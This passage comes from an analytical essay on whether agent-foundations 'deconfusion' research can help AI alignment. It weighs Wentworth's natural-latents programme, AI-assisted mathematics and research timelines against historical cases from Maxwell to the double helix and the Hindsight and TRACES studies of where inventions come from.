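where the sum runs over the programs *p* that make a fixed computer *U* print something starting with *x*, and $\ell(p)$ is a program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations dominate. The theorist predicted that a language model shown such sequences in its prompt would continue them reasonably well without further training, and it apparently does. The theorist called the link to agent foundations "very loose". It is a real prediction about trained networks, but it is about how they predict, and a system can be very good at prediction without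 pursuing anything.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* gives a better idea of what would satisfy the critics. One of its questions is how to determine whether a machine learning system is, or contains, an optimizer or an agent. An answer could help people evaluate real systems for safety, and it would have to apply to language models, whether or not they turned out to be agents.

### The fluxions wager

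The 2026 story about Newton's "fluxions" defends general theory without claiming that the theory will succeed. In the story, set in 1666, Isaac notices that coffee cools faster when it is very hot and that pendulums also change speed in a regular way. He suspects that both belong to a larger class, which may also include economies and beliefs, and that some members of the class will be dangerous to England. Meanwhile, coffee becomes a profitable business, and researchers who have started to study how it works inside ask Isaac why he doesn't join them.

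We know what Isaac was looking for. If *T* is the temperature of the coffee and *R* that of the room, and θ is the angle of a pendulum of length *L*, then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - R), \qquad \frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta.$$

In a room at 20 °C, coffee at 80 °C cools twice as fast as coffee at 50 °C, because it is twice as far above room temperature. Both equations relate a quantity to how it is changing, so they are differential equations. Isaac can't write either of them down. He replies that coffee may belong to a small and peculiar class of fluxions, and its details may not help him understand the dangerous kinds. With more time he would gladly study one kind after another, but he fears that time is short, so he bets on a general theory, knowing that he will probably make no progress.

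The story gives three ways the bet could fail. Isaac's fear may be groundless, his vague idea may correspond to nothing, or the things he has in mind may be real but have no general theory. It concludes that asking him to base his theory more closely on coffee would be "meaningless" in all three cases, but this doesn't follow. Someone who measured a cup of coffee would find that it cools at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between it and the room, which is a good clue to what a general theory must contain. If Isaac's theory predicted a different rate, he would know that it was wrong.

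A reader of Altair's post gave an example of measurement coming before theory. Biologists noticed that the rate at which animals use energy rises roughly as the three-quarter power of their body mass, and other researchers later derived this pattern from the way blood vessels branch to supply the body. The reader suggested that agency might also belong with complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate the rest.

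The argument is a wager, so its strength also depends on the odds. Suppose three things each have an even chance of being true: dangerous AI will differ greatly from present models, a general theory exists, and people will find it in time. If these are independent, the bet succeeds one time in eight, close to Dewey's estimate of 10 percent. A bet like that can be worth making when few people are making it. It becomes less attractive the longer trained networks remain the route to more capable AI, because the danger will then come from the "corner".

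### Making trained networks the object

In 2021 Shimi defended deconfusion without relying on the bet on future systems, calling the need for it a bottleneck for alignment whatever approach one takes. People who train or test existing models also have to say what they mean by "deception" or "goal". Even someone who expects AI to turn out aligned by default has to explain what would happen by default, which Shimi thought was still quite confusing. One can extend this argument by making trained networks the main subject of deconfusion. For example, language models may not have goals in the sense that theorists had in mind, yet they get things done. A researcher could ask what makes that possible and test the answer on the models.

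Some theory now starts from the methods by which people train and supervise models. The computer scientist Aaron Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course taught in autumn 2026, treats human feedback as a way of combining many people's preferences, a subject that economists have studied for decades. One of the topics is what happens when preferences form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst:

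| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C |
| Second | B, C, A |
| Third | C, A, B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers commonly fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score *r*, but no scores can match these majorities, because they would require

$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).$$

The instruction "train the model to give the answer people prefer" doesn't always have a definite meaning, even when everyone's preferences are clear and the training works perfectly. Recognizing this is a small piece of deconfusion about a method in use, and developers could check how often preference cycles occur in their data.

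This defence gives little specific support to agent foundations. If every approach to alignment needs clearer concepts, an interpretability team can use the argument as easily as MIRI can. It supports having people who are good at clarifying concepts, but leaves open whether they should work on ideal agents, neural networks or voting rules.

Theorists who worry about much more capable AI argue that a mind that keeps discovering things also keeps changing, and that strong pressures inside it will remake anything that doesn't have to stay as it is. Researchers could understand exactly how today's networks represent goals and find that none of it applies to such a mind. This is a reason to look for properties that would survive the change. But nobody has yet seen an AI system change itself that thoroughly, so the argument depends on the same kind of reasoning about future agents that critics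 distrust.

### Wentworth's Plan

John Wentworth has the most developed scheme for connecting a theory of concepts to trained networks. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023), he proposes to clear up confusions about agency and abstraction until interpretability works and keeps working on new systems. Researchers would then look inside an AI system for a concept that could serve as a good target and "Retarget the Search", which means redirecting the system's own problem-solving ability toward that concept. He treats this as one of many possible plans. He chooses research topics by asking which problems would block a wide range of plans, and he thinks abstraction blocks most of them.

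Wentworth hypothesizes that many kinds of minds will come to use roughly the same concepts if they develop in the same environment. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) uses a box of gas to explain why. The molecules collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. Soon an observer can predict only what follows from the gas's total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This limit comes from the gas itself, so it applies equally to a person, an alien or a superintelligence. Anyone who wants to predict gases therefore has a reason to use a concept like temperature.

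His main technical idea, the "natural latent", makes this more exact. Take two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a summary Λ. It must be possible to work out Λ, at least approximately, from either part alone. And once Λ is known, neither part may tell us anything more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) \approx P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Suppose the parts are the two halves of a box of gas at equilibrium, with the number of molecules and the volume already known. Temperature meets both conditions because we can measure it in either half, and once we know it, we can learn nothing useful about the molecules on the right from those on the left. The position of a single molecule fails because we can't determine it from the other half. A summary that meets both conditions captures all the information the parts share.

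Natural latents identify which information matters over long distances, but the update acknowledges that they don't specify how a mind should represent it or what laws connect the high-level quantities. Wentworth also wants to study the question from the side of minds, by training different networks on data from the physical world and looking for concepts they share. He describes that side as "wide open".

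Some readers who know the Plan well have objected to it. One compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. This reader thought natural latents lumped together things that should be kept apart, such as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another said that asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy, which involves many separate ideas.

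Another, more specific doubt was that some patterns that look natural may only suit human minds. Wentworth wondered why engineers and scientists so often draw systems as boxes joined by lines. A reader suggested that they do so because people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not −96 °C, because it would need an enormous number of arrows. If this limit explains why such diagrams are common, a more capable mind might not use them.

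People worry even more about retargeting, because it assumes that a mind contains a search whose goal can be changed without rebuilding the rest. One critic imagined editing a person who will spend 50 years alone on a well-stocked island, to make them spend much of that time on a particular unsolved mathematics problem. Sooner or later the person will ask why they are doing this. Removing the habit of asking such questions would probably ruin them as a mathematician, since solving hard problems means constantly asking which questions are worth pursuing. A more hopeful reader replied that people can make decent plans for goals they don't share, so some of their planning ability must be easy to redirect. The critic granted this for ten minutes but not for decades. Experiments that redirect language models over short tasks would therefore not settle the disagreement.

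Wentworth's approach gives researchers something to look for inside networks, which Altair's doesn't yet do. It can also fail in more ways, because it requires that AI systems share concepts with humans, that those concepts include human values, and that people can redirect the system's search. One reader doubted the second requirement, arguing that "love" and "humor" may come naturally to humans because of how human minds work, and that an AI system that learned about the same world might have no use for them.

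### When AI proves the theorems

All of these defences either predate AI systems that can do research mathematics at the highest level or take little account of them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal versions of the company's AI, Claude. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Agent foundations researchers spend much of their time trying to prove theorems, so one might expect these systems to help them enormously.

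In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it. The proof was so routine that he balked at writing out its hundreds of pages. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. If this is typical and language models can write the proofs, good definitions become more valuable, and a person who can supply them gets far more done than before. That would be a new argument for deconfusion, and a better one than MIRI had in 2018.

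The problems that MIRI left behind seem to fit this description. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a discussion of what mathematicians might now do about AI risk, one participant says that many of these problems are ill-defined or too hard. The participant's example is a "counterlogical", a statement about what would follow if some false piece of mathematics were true. An agent might need to reason this way to work out what would happen if its own program gave a different output than it actually does. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, so "if 7 were even, then 7 + 1 would be odd" and "if 7 were even, then pigs would fly" both count as true, but people feel that the first is better. Before a machine can prove anything useful about counterlogicals, someone has to list the properties that a sensible theory of them must have, and nobody knows how to write that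 list.

Reports from theorists who use AI partly agree with this. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (March 2026), Wentworth, who evidently wrote the main answer, says that his collaborator David Lorell tries to give work to language models at least once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few into a dense proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense together. Asked later about the newer models Fable and Sol, he said they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was too early to reach a verdict. AI capabilities have changed so much within the year that the March assessment is weak evidence about models at the end of 2026.

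Conceptual work might be slower to automate. David Demitri Africa reports Rohin Shah's view that theoretical computer science will probably speed up less than machine learning, because it is hard to verify that someone has abstracted a problem correctly. In machine learning, an AI system can try many ideas and keep those that raise a score. A proof checker can verify that a theorem follows from a definition of "agent", but not that the definition captures what people were worried about.

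So far, AI has mostly helped alignment theory after that step. The safety company Resolution used AI agents to translate a large existing theorem, on the "resolution of singularities", into a form that a computer can check. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, a researcher and some agents wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the published mathematics. The agents then carried it out in about a week, producing a library of roughly 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000. The theorem underlies singular learning theory, which connects the shape of a network's "loss landscape" (its error at every possible setting of the weights) with how the network learns. Wentworth thinks that this theory, or something like it, is needed to understand how networks represent the world. Resolution has used the library to extend parts of the theory.

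This saved a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show whether the theory has the right concepts. One of Wentworth's readers argued that the basic form of the theory doesn't have them, because it describes a learner that considers every setting of the weights, whereas real training moves by small steps from its current setting. Suppose that a skill needs 1,000 pieces of machinery arranged exactly right. If none of them helps until all are in place, the number of steps needed grows like $e^{1000c}$, where *c* depends on the training method, and the network will never learn the skill. If it can learn the pieces in useful chunks of at most 50, the number is closer to $e^{50c}$. On this view, a theory of networks has to describe the order in which they can learn things as well as the end result. A person made this objection, and formal checking would not have revealed it, because the mathematics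 contains no mistake.

Machines may come to make such objections too. Mathematicians have been wrong before about which part of their job was safe. *The Second Machine Turn* (2025) describes how Gauss spent years calculating the orbits of asteroids and Legendre counted primes by hand up to 400,000. When electronic computers made this work trivial, mathematicians came to value proofs and abstract concepts, which seemed furthest from calculation. Now that machines can also prove theorems, the retreat to definitions looks like the same move.

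In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* observed that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. In October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* about a large release of AI mathematics by OpenAI, crediting its 372 papers with "clever new ideas". Ideas for proving a given statement are still easier to check than a decision about what "agent" should mean, but the August observation predates that release and is weak evidence of what AI can do now. AI systems also help to choose the questions. While a survey for mathematicians interested in AI safety was being written, Claude and GPT produced more than 100 pages of open problems, arranged in eight research agendas.

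Aaronson gives a reason to want human understanding even if AI can supply the ideas. He expects mathematicians who understood the new results could use them in all sorts of ways, unless people are content to leave the understanding to AI too. Whether to do so is partly a matter of taste in mathematics, but it is a safety question in alignment, because people would be relying on the kind of system they are trying to make safe to understand the problem for them.

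### Whether the concepts can arrive in time

In March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* asked theorists how they were using AI. It took the prevailing view to be that such work can't be finished fast enough if very powerful AI arrives soon. Altair thought in 2025 that he might need a few more years to have a theory worth testing, but he may not have that long if that view is right.

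More money and staff may not solve this. *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes work that many people can do at once from serial work, in which each step depends on the one before. It claims that serial work is the bottleneck in alignment. In 2018, this was Soares's reason for starting early. By 2026, the same reasoning mostly counts against starting long projects, unless AI can also speed up the serial steps.

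In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that people don't have to finish theoretical alignment research for it to be useful. Future AIs could take over an agenda that would take people decades, and the clearer it is by then, the better people will be able to direct them. If it is unclear, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, because work on controlling or interpreting language models is more likely to be useful soon anyway. By this argument, deconfusion should come first, because it produces the clear problem statement that people would hand over.

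The commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepted that half-finished theory is better than nothing, but thought that short timelines still reduce its value about tenfold, because people could instead work on policy or the safety of existing models. A mistaken agenda might also send future AI researchers in the wrong direction. And the argument is suspiciously convenient for theorists, who would like their work to still matter. These objections don't refute Nesov, whose argument shows only that unfinished theory has some value, but they do mean that theorists need some evidence that their particular agenda is a good starting point.

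Someone also has to give the AIs the agenda. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AIs doing research inside a company will work on what its leaders choose, so they may never spend time on an unpopular line of theory. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that companies sell access to nearly their best models and outsiders can use those for whatever research they like. Others replied that companies might keep the best models and most of the computing power for themselves once AI speeds up their own research. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives that reply some support, since Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used models that outsiders couldn't. But Resolution's work cost about as much as a researcher's salary, which a small organization could afford.

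The handover also assumes that people can state the problem well enough for someone else to work on it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, doubts this even for human mathematicians. In the 2026 discussion of what they might do, he wrote that he didn't think it was feasible to point them at the parts of alignment that matter. They tend not to stay with a large unresolved question for years while keeping their basic ideas provisional. He estimated that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. If he is right, there is no clear agenda to give to an AI system either, and people would have trouble recognizing a good answer if it produced one. Wentworth expects to run into the same limit. He plans to give some work to AI if time is short, but thinks progress will still depend mostly on whether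 people understand enough to tell good work from "slop".

Benson-Tilsen would rather have scientists work on increasing human intelligence. Another participant agreed and wanted to halt research on general AI in the meantime, and MIRI eventually reached roughly the same position. They accept the 2018 argument's premise that people are too confused to build general AI safely, but they no longer expect deconfusion to catch up while AI development continues.

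## Does the history of science support the argument?

Defenders of deconfusion often use famous historical cases to argue that clearer concepts can arrive early enough to be useful. One reader of *Agent foundations* gave a long list that included Galileo's idea of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines. These cases support the argument only if the new concept added something that more measurement would not have supplied. If the work is also supposed to make a technology safer, it matters how long people took to put the concept to use.

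### Fields, simultaneity and computation

Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell had plenty of data. Hans Christian Ørsted had found in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle, and Faraday found in 1831 that moving a magnet near a wire produces a current. Many theorists described these effects as forces acting directly between distant objects. Faraday instead pictured lines of force filling the space between them, and Maxwell turned the picture into equations for a field, which has a value at every point in space. He could then ask what the field does where there are no charges or currents. He concluded that a changing electric field produces a magnetic one, and that disturbances in the field should therefore travel as waves, at a speed of

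$$c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_0\,\varepsilon_0}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1.257 \times 10^{-6})(8.854 \times 10^{-12})}} \approx 3.00 \times 10^{8}\ \text{m/s}.$$

Physicists can measure these two constants using currents and charged plates, without any light. The wave speed calculated from them was close to the measured speed of light, so Maxwell concluded in the 1860s that light is an electromagnetic wave. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves with electrical equipment in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending messages with them by 1896. Maxwell's concept led about 30 years later to a technology that nobody had been looking for, but the concept itself began with decades of experiments.

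Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity also came after most of the relevant measurements. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed in 1887 to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out equations that fitted such results, but he regarded the altered time in them as a mathematical device. Einstein asked what people mean when they call two distant events simultaneous, and answered with a procedure for synchronizing clocks by light signals. Observers who follow it while moving relative to each other will disagree. If two events happen at the same moment at points a distance Δ*x* apart along a railway platform, then for passengers on a train passing at speed *v* they are separated by

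$$|\Delta t'| = \frac{v\,\Delta x}{c^2\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

Einstein showed that two events that are simultaneous for someone standing beside a railway track can happen at different times for someone on a moving train. For events 300 metres apart along the track and a train moving at 30 metres a second, the difference is about a ten-trillionth of a second, which is why nobody had noticed it. This is a very pure case of deconfusion, because Einstein removed an assumption that people didn't know they were making. Designers of particle accelerators needed special relativity by the 1940s, and engineers later had to correct the clocks on GPS satellites, which were first launched in 1978.

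Alan Turing had the least data of the three and perhaps needed the least. His 1936 paper settled Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given mathematical statement is provable. People already knew many mechanical procedures but had no agreed definition of one. Turing reduced what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper to a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Alonzo Church had answered the same question slightly earlier with a different definition, but it was Turing's analysis that convinced Kurt Gödel that the right definition had been found.

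The definition made it possible to prove that there are problems no computer can solve. Suppose a program *H* could determine whether any program will eventually stop on a given input. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program, uses *H* to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, *D* runs forever if *H* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *H* predicts that it won't. *H* is wrong either way, so *H* cannot exist. Nobody could have established this by testing any number of programs.

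Turing's paper is good evidence that people can find the right concept before a machine exists, but weaker evidence that the machine's builders will need it. Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer in 1941 without using Turing's theory, and historians still dispute how much the paper influenced the designers of the first computers that stored their programs in memory, which ran in 1948.

Alex Altair, whose post started that discussion, also said that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. They had a great deal of help from experiments. Chemists discovered fission by accident in 1938, and Enrico Fermi's group built about 30 smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that sustained a chain reaction in 1942. Even so, the Castle Bravo test of 1954 exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had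 wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion.

### Steam engines

Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Engineers then made steam engines several times more efficient before anyone had published a general theory of what they can do. John Smeaton did it by testing one part after another, and James Watt by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Sadi Carnot published the first such theory in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave thermodynamics a sound basis around 1850.

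What they lacked was any idea of how far the improvement could go. Carnot showed that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives it off at $T_c$, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction

$$\eta_{\max} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

of that heat into work. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19 percent, however well someone builds the engine. With steam at 500 °C it is about 61 percent. An engineer who knows this will try to raise the temperature and won't waste time looking for a miraculous substitute for steam. Rudolf Diesel began designing his engine in the 1890s as an attempt to get close to Carnot's ideal.

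Carnot got this result while falsely believing that heat was an indestructible fluid. A concept can therefore be very useful while it is still partly confused, so its usefulness doesn't show that the confusion has gone.

Both sides can cite the steam engine. It supports MIRI's premise that people can build powerful machines without understanding them, and it shows that a later theory can explain limits that trial and error had not revealed. But the industry didn't have to wait for the theory, and the theory wasn't the main thing that made engines safe. Boilers often exploded, and one popular explanation was that overheated water broke down into hydrogen, which then ignited. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this on actual boilers and found it was wrong. Safer boilers came mostly from such tests, along with better valves, inspections and construction codes. Engineers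 could learn this way because a boiler explosion, though it might kill many people, left others alive to investigate, whereas MIRI's argument assumes that the worst AI failures would leave no one alive to do so.

### The double helix

In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue published in September 2023, Thomas Kwa doubted that early deconfusion deserved large resources. He had just spent a year at MIRI. Kwa repeated an example from David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out the basic mysteries of life from first principles. John von Neumann designed an abstract machine that could copy itself, and reasoned that hereditary information must be digital so that errors could be corrected. But Francis Crick, Rosalind Franklin and James Watson found the structure of DNA using X-ray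 images of it. Kwa suspected that intelligence might be similar. Theory had not enabled biologists to design a bacterium whose descendants could live only on cellulose, so he thought it probably wouldn't let anyone design an agent that would only ever want to make diamonds.

A commenter called aysja replied that this left out the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. In his 1944 book *What Is Life?*, Schrödinger argued that genes must be very stable, which suggests atoms held in a fixed arrangement, as in a crystal. But an ordinary crystal repeats the same unit, so it can hold very little information. He concluded that genes must be an "aperiodic crystal", a stable arrangement that doesn't repeat. With only four kinds of unit, a chain of *n* units can take $4^n$ forms, more than a million when *n* is 10. According to aysja, this idea guided Watson and Crick's search and probably made it much faster,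 since many biologists at the time thought that genes were made of protein.

The commenter's broader claim was that theory shows people which facts to collect. Kwa had cited neuroscientists who thought that being able to measure individual neurons would help them more than any theory. That would be encouraging for people who study neural networks, since they can already measure every "neuron". Aysja, who had trained in neuroscience, drew the opposite lesson from a century of increasingly detailed brain data. When aysja investigated whether the whole cortex works in the same way, almost none of the enormous literature on its structure helped, because nobody knew how structure related to function.

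The historical evidence on Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* partly supports each side. The Nobel Prize organization's essay *Perspectives* reports that all three men who shared the prize for the structure of DNA said Schrödinger had sparked their interest in the subject. Cobb (2015) describes a letter of August 1953, a few months after the discovery, which shows that Crick saw the connection between the double helix and Schrödinger's ideas. But Cobb adds that scientists and historians still argue over whether the book had any influence on the race to crack the genetic code. The book certainly drew people to the problem, but that doesn't show that it guided them to the answer.

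The idea was also less a deduction from first principles than aysja suggested. A bibliographer's note on the book, *What is life?*, describes it as a popularization of ideas from a 1935 paper by Max Delbrück and Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky, which drew on experiments in which X-rays caused mutations in fruit flies. The concept can't have led anyone away from protein, because Schrödinger himself assumed that the aperiodic crystal was a protein. The evidence for DNA came from experiments that Oswald Avery and two colleagues published in 1944, the same year as Schrödinger's book. IUCr's *Aperiodic crystal* also notes this coincidence.

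Von Neumann deserves more credit than Kwa's summary suggests. Schrödinger thought that chromosomes contained both the plan of an organism and the means of carrying it out, which the biologist Sydney Brenner called his "fundamental error". Chromosomes hold a description of the machinery, but other parts of the cell build it. Von Neumann had kept the instructions separate from the machine that reads them, and Brenner credited him with making the distinction clear. But the people who worked out the structure of DNA didn't get the distinction from von Neumann, who had little influence on their discovery. Schrödinger influenced it a great deal despite his error.

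Kwa accepted much of the reply. He agreed that the ideas Watson and Crick used to decide where to look were important. He also withdrew his claim that physicists would have found relativity easily if they had known about such things as drifting GPS clocks, noting that Lorentz had the equations by 1904 and still didn't have Einstein's theory. But Einstein published the theory only a year later, and Henri Poincaré was close to it too, so this is weak evidence that the concept was hard to find.

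From this, Kwa argued more generally that a field can invest in better instruments, experiments or deconfusion, and that each brings smaller returns as people do more of it. Physics and biology lacked theory early on, so returns to deconfusion were high. Both fields have since matured, and experiments and engineering now limit them more. For instance, Kwa didn't expect a unified theory to cure cancer, because biologists already know that cancer has many different mechanisms.

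He wasn't sure what this meant for AI. People's confusion about agency suggests that the field is young, while the size and success of machine learning suggest that it isn't. He thought that engineering might be enough to build AGI but that alignment would still need theory, and that nobody yet knew whether intelligence was as messy as cancer. This picture is plausible but hard to use as a forecast, because people usually learn that a field lacked theory only after someone has supplied it.

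### Forgotten concepts and forgotten experiments

A critic in the discussion of *Agent foundations* objected to arguing from such cases at all. People remember Einstein's confidence in his theory because it turned out to be right, but they don't hear about the equally elegant ideas that came to nothing. Most pure mathematics never finds a practical use. The world follows fairly compact mathematical rules, but infinitely many other compact rules don't describe it.

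Crick himself supplied a good example in 1957, when he, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed an explanation of how DNA specifies the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. DNA is written in four letters, and three letters seemed to stand for one amino acid. Nothing marks where each group of three begins, so a cell might start reading in the wrong place. Crick and his colleagues suggested that only some triplets have a meaning, and that no meaningful triplet ever appears across the join between two others.

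This rules out AAA, because AAAAAA contains it in several positions, and the other three triplets of a single letter for the same reason. The remaining 60 fall into groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which are the same letters rotated. The code can use only one from each group, because ACGACG also contains the other two. So the largest possible number of meaningful triplets is

$$\frac{4^3 - 4}{3} = 20,$$

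exactly the number of amino acids. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave the protein-making machinery of cells a strand containing only one letter. It produced a chain of a single amino acid, so a triplet that the theory had forbidden did have a meaning. The real code uses 61 of the 64 triplets for amino acids and has none of this elegance.

Another participant replied that most experiments come to nothing too, and nobody concludes that experimenting is hopeless. What matters is how much the successes are worth. If a project costs *c* and has a probability *p* of producing something worth *V*, it is worth doing when

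$$pV > c.$$

The participant thought that philosophical and mathematical thinking had produced a very large share of scientific progress, enough to make up for many failures. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses conceptual work because it usually fails. But famous cases are evidence only that *V* can be enormous. They can't be used to estimate *p*, because nobody kept a list of the attempts.

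The critic replied that a failed experiment at least rules something out, whereas a mathematician can keep proving correct theorems about the wrong thing indefinitely. The concepts on the list that succeeded also did so partly because people tested them and repaired or discarded early versions. Crick's code lasted only four years because Nirenberg and Matthaei had a way to test it. Logical induction has no comparable test, since its proofs are correct whether or not it helps anyone understand an AI system.

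### Counting the events behind inventions

Some researchers have tried to avoid anecdotes by starting from finished inventions and tracing everything that contributed to them. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) was the largest early attempt. Teams of specialists studied 20 American weapon systems and other military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a night-vision scope. Each team listed the science and technology that was new compared with an earlier system for the same job, then traced each item back to "events", each a new idea together with the work to examine or test it. The teams had about three months per system and identified 710 events, all since the Second World War.

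In a 1967 summary of the results, Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported that a recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95 percent of the 710 events. Undirected science, done to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for 0.3 percent, or about two events. On its face, this result counts strongly against funding research without an application.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It traced five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a method of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). About 70 percent of the events it counted were "nonmission" research, done with no particular application in mind.

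The best-known reason for the disagreement is that TRACES looked further back. Hindsight covered roughly 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Its history of ferrites, for example, began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and reached a commercial product in the early 1950s. In TRACES, about 70 percent of the nonmission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, so a study like Hindsight would have missed them.

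This can't be the whole explanation. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission, and about 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. Even if all the other 30 events did too, nonmission research would still make up 21 of 51 events, or 41 percent, which is far more than 0.3 percent. In Hindsight, events also became rarer well before the 20-year limit, which suggests that a somewhat longer period would not have changed its results much.

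The studies also differed in what they traced. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with its predecessor, so it didn't count anything that both relied on, such as Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations. TRACES covered the research behind new kinds of civilian product, up to when each one appeared. The researchers also classified events differently, and their sponsors had different interests. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its spending produced better weapons, while the National Science Foundation exists largely to pay for basic research. The results fit Kwa's suggestion fairly well, since undirected research contributed a lot to new inventions and very little to upgrades of established ones.

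Hindsight's own report doesn't support the harsher reading of its figures. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wrote that the project had not examined the role of basic science, and doubted that anyone could have invented radio without Maxwell and Hertz. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science enters technology mainly as a well-established general theory, or through textbooks and university courses, and might show its value over 50 years or more. This resembles Soares's example of infinity. But if dangerous AI arrives within a few years, as some people expect, research that takes 50 years to prove useful will be too late.

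Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to medicine in 1976. They had physicians choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then identified 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. About 41 percent of the articles reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62 percent described basic research. These results depend heavily on judgement, and when Jonathan Grant and colleagues reassessed the study in 2003, they concluded that it was not repeatable or reliable. Using citations instead, they estimated that only 2 to 21 percent of the research behind advances in newborn care was basic.

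Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) followed citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles instead of relying on expert judgement. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 percent of patents link back to an article and that 80 percent of articles with at least one citation link forward to a patent, typically two to four steps away. Issues in Science and Technology's *Beyond Patents* questions how well patents measure innovation. Citations are also only a loose sign that a patent depended on earlier work, since people cite such work in a patent mainly to mark out what is legally new.

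All four studies measure basic research or science in general, and conceptual work is only a part of either. A chemist who measures one crystal after another, with no use in mind, is doing nonmission research and may never need a new concept. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if it tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, which people usually do by experiment. MIRI's research had a definite purpose, so by the standards of Hindsight or TRACES it might well count as directed. So neither the 0.3 percent nor the 70 percent is an estimate of how often work like MIRI's succeeds.

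Two of Hindsight's less famous findings are more relevant to the argument. It identified four bodies of scientific work that an especially large number of weapons relied on, one of which included information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 by defining "information" exactly. Most of the research in these four areas was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail the problems design engineers faced, which favours conceptual work done close to practice.

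The teams also examined a sample of important contributions by people who were not among the recognized experts. The successful researcher had often disagreed with colleagues about the merit of an approach and found new funding elsewhere. This weakens Dewey's inference from AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's work, but only a little, because the teams sampled only successes. None of the four studies followed a set of conceptual projects, popular or unpopular, from the beginning to count how many succeeded.

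## Is there a general theory of agency to find, and would it describe trained networks?

Deconfusing agency can help with alignment only if agents have enough in common for a general theory to exist and that theory describes the networks developers train. People in agent foundations disagree even about whether such a theory exists. Since 2025, researchers have begun to check how well some of its proposed parts fit trained systems.

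### Confusing or only complicated

In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, criticizes the title phrase, which people in the field often use to argue for more theory and slower AI development. Wyeth takes "confused" to mean that people lack even the concepts to discuss agency, and is about 65 percent confident that this description is wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields already contain a great deal of knowledge about agents, and they share tools such as probability theory. Wyeth thinks one person can, with difficulty, learn all these fields well enough to see how they connect, and that they probably contain enough to define most of the concepts people need.

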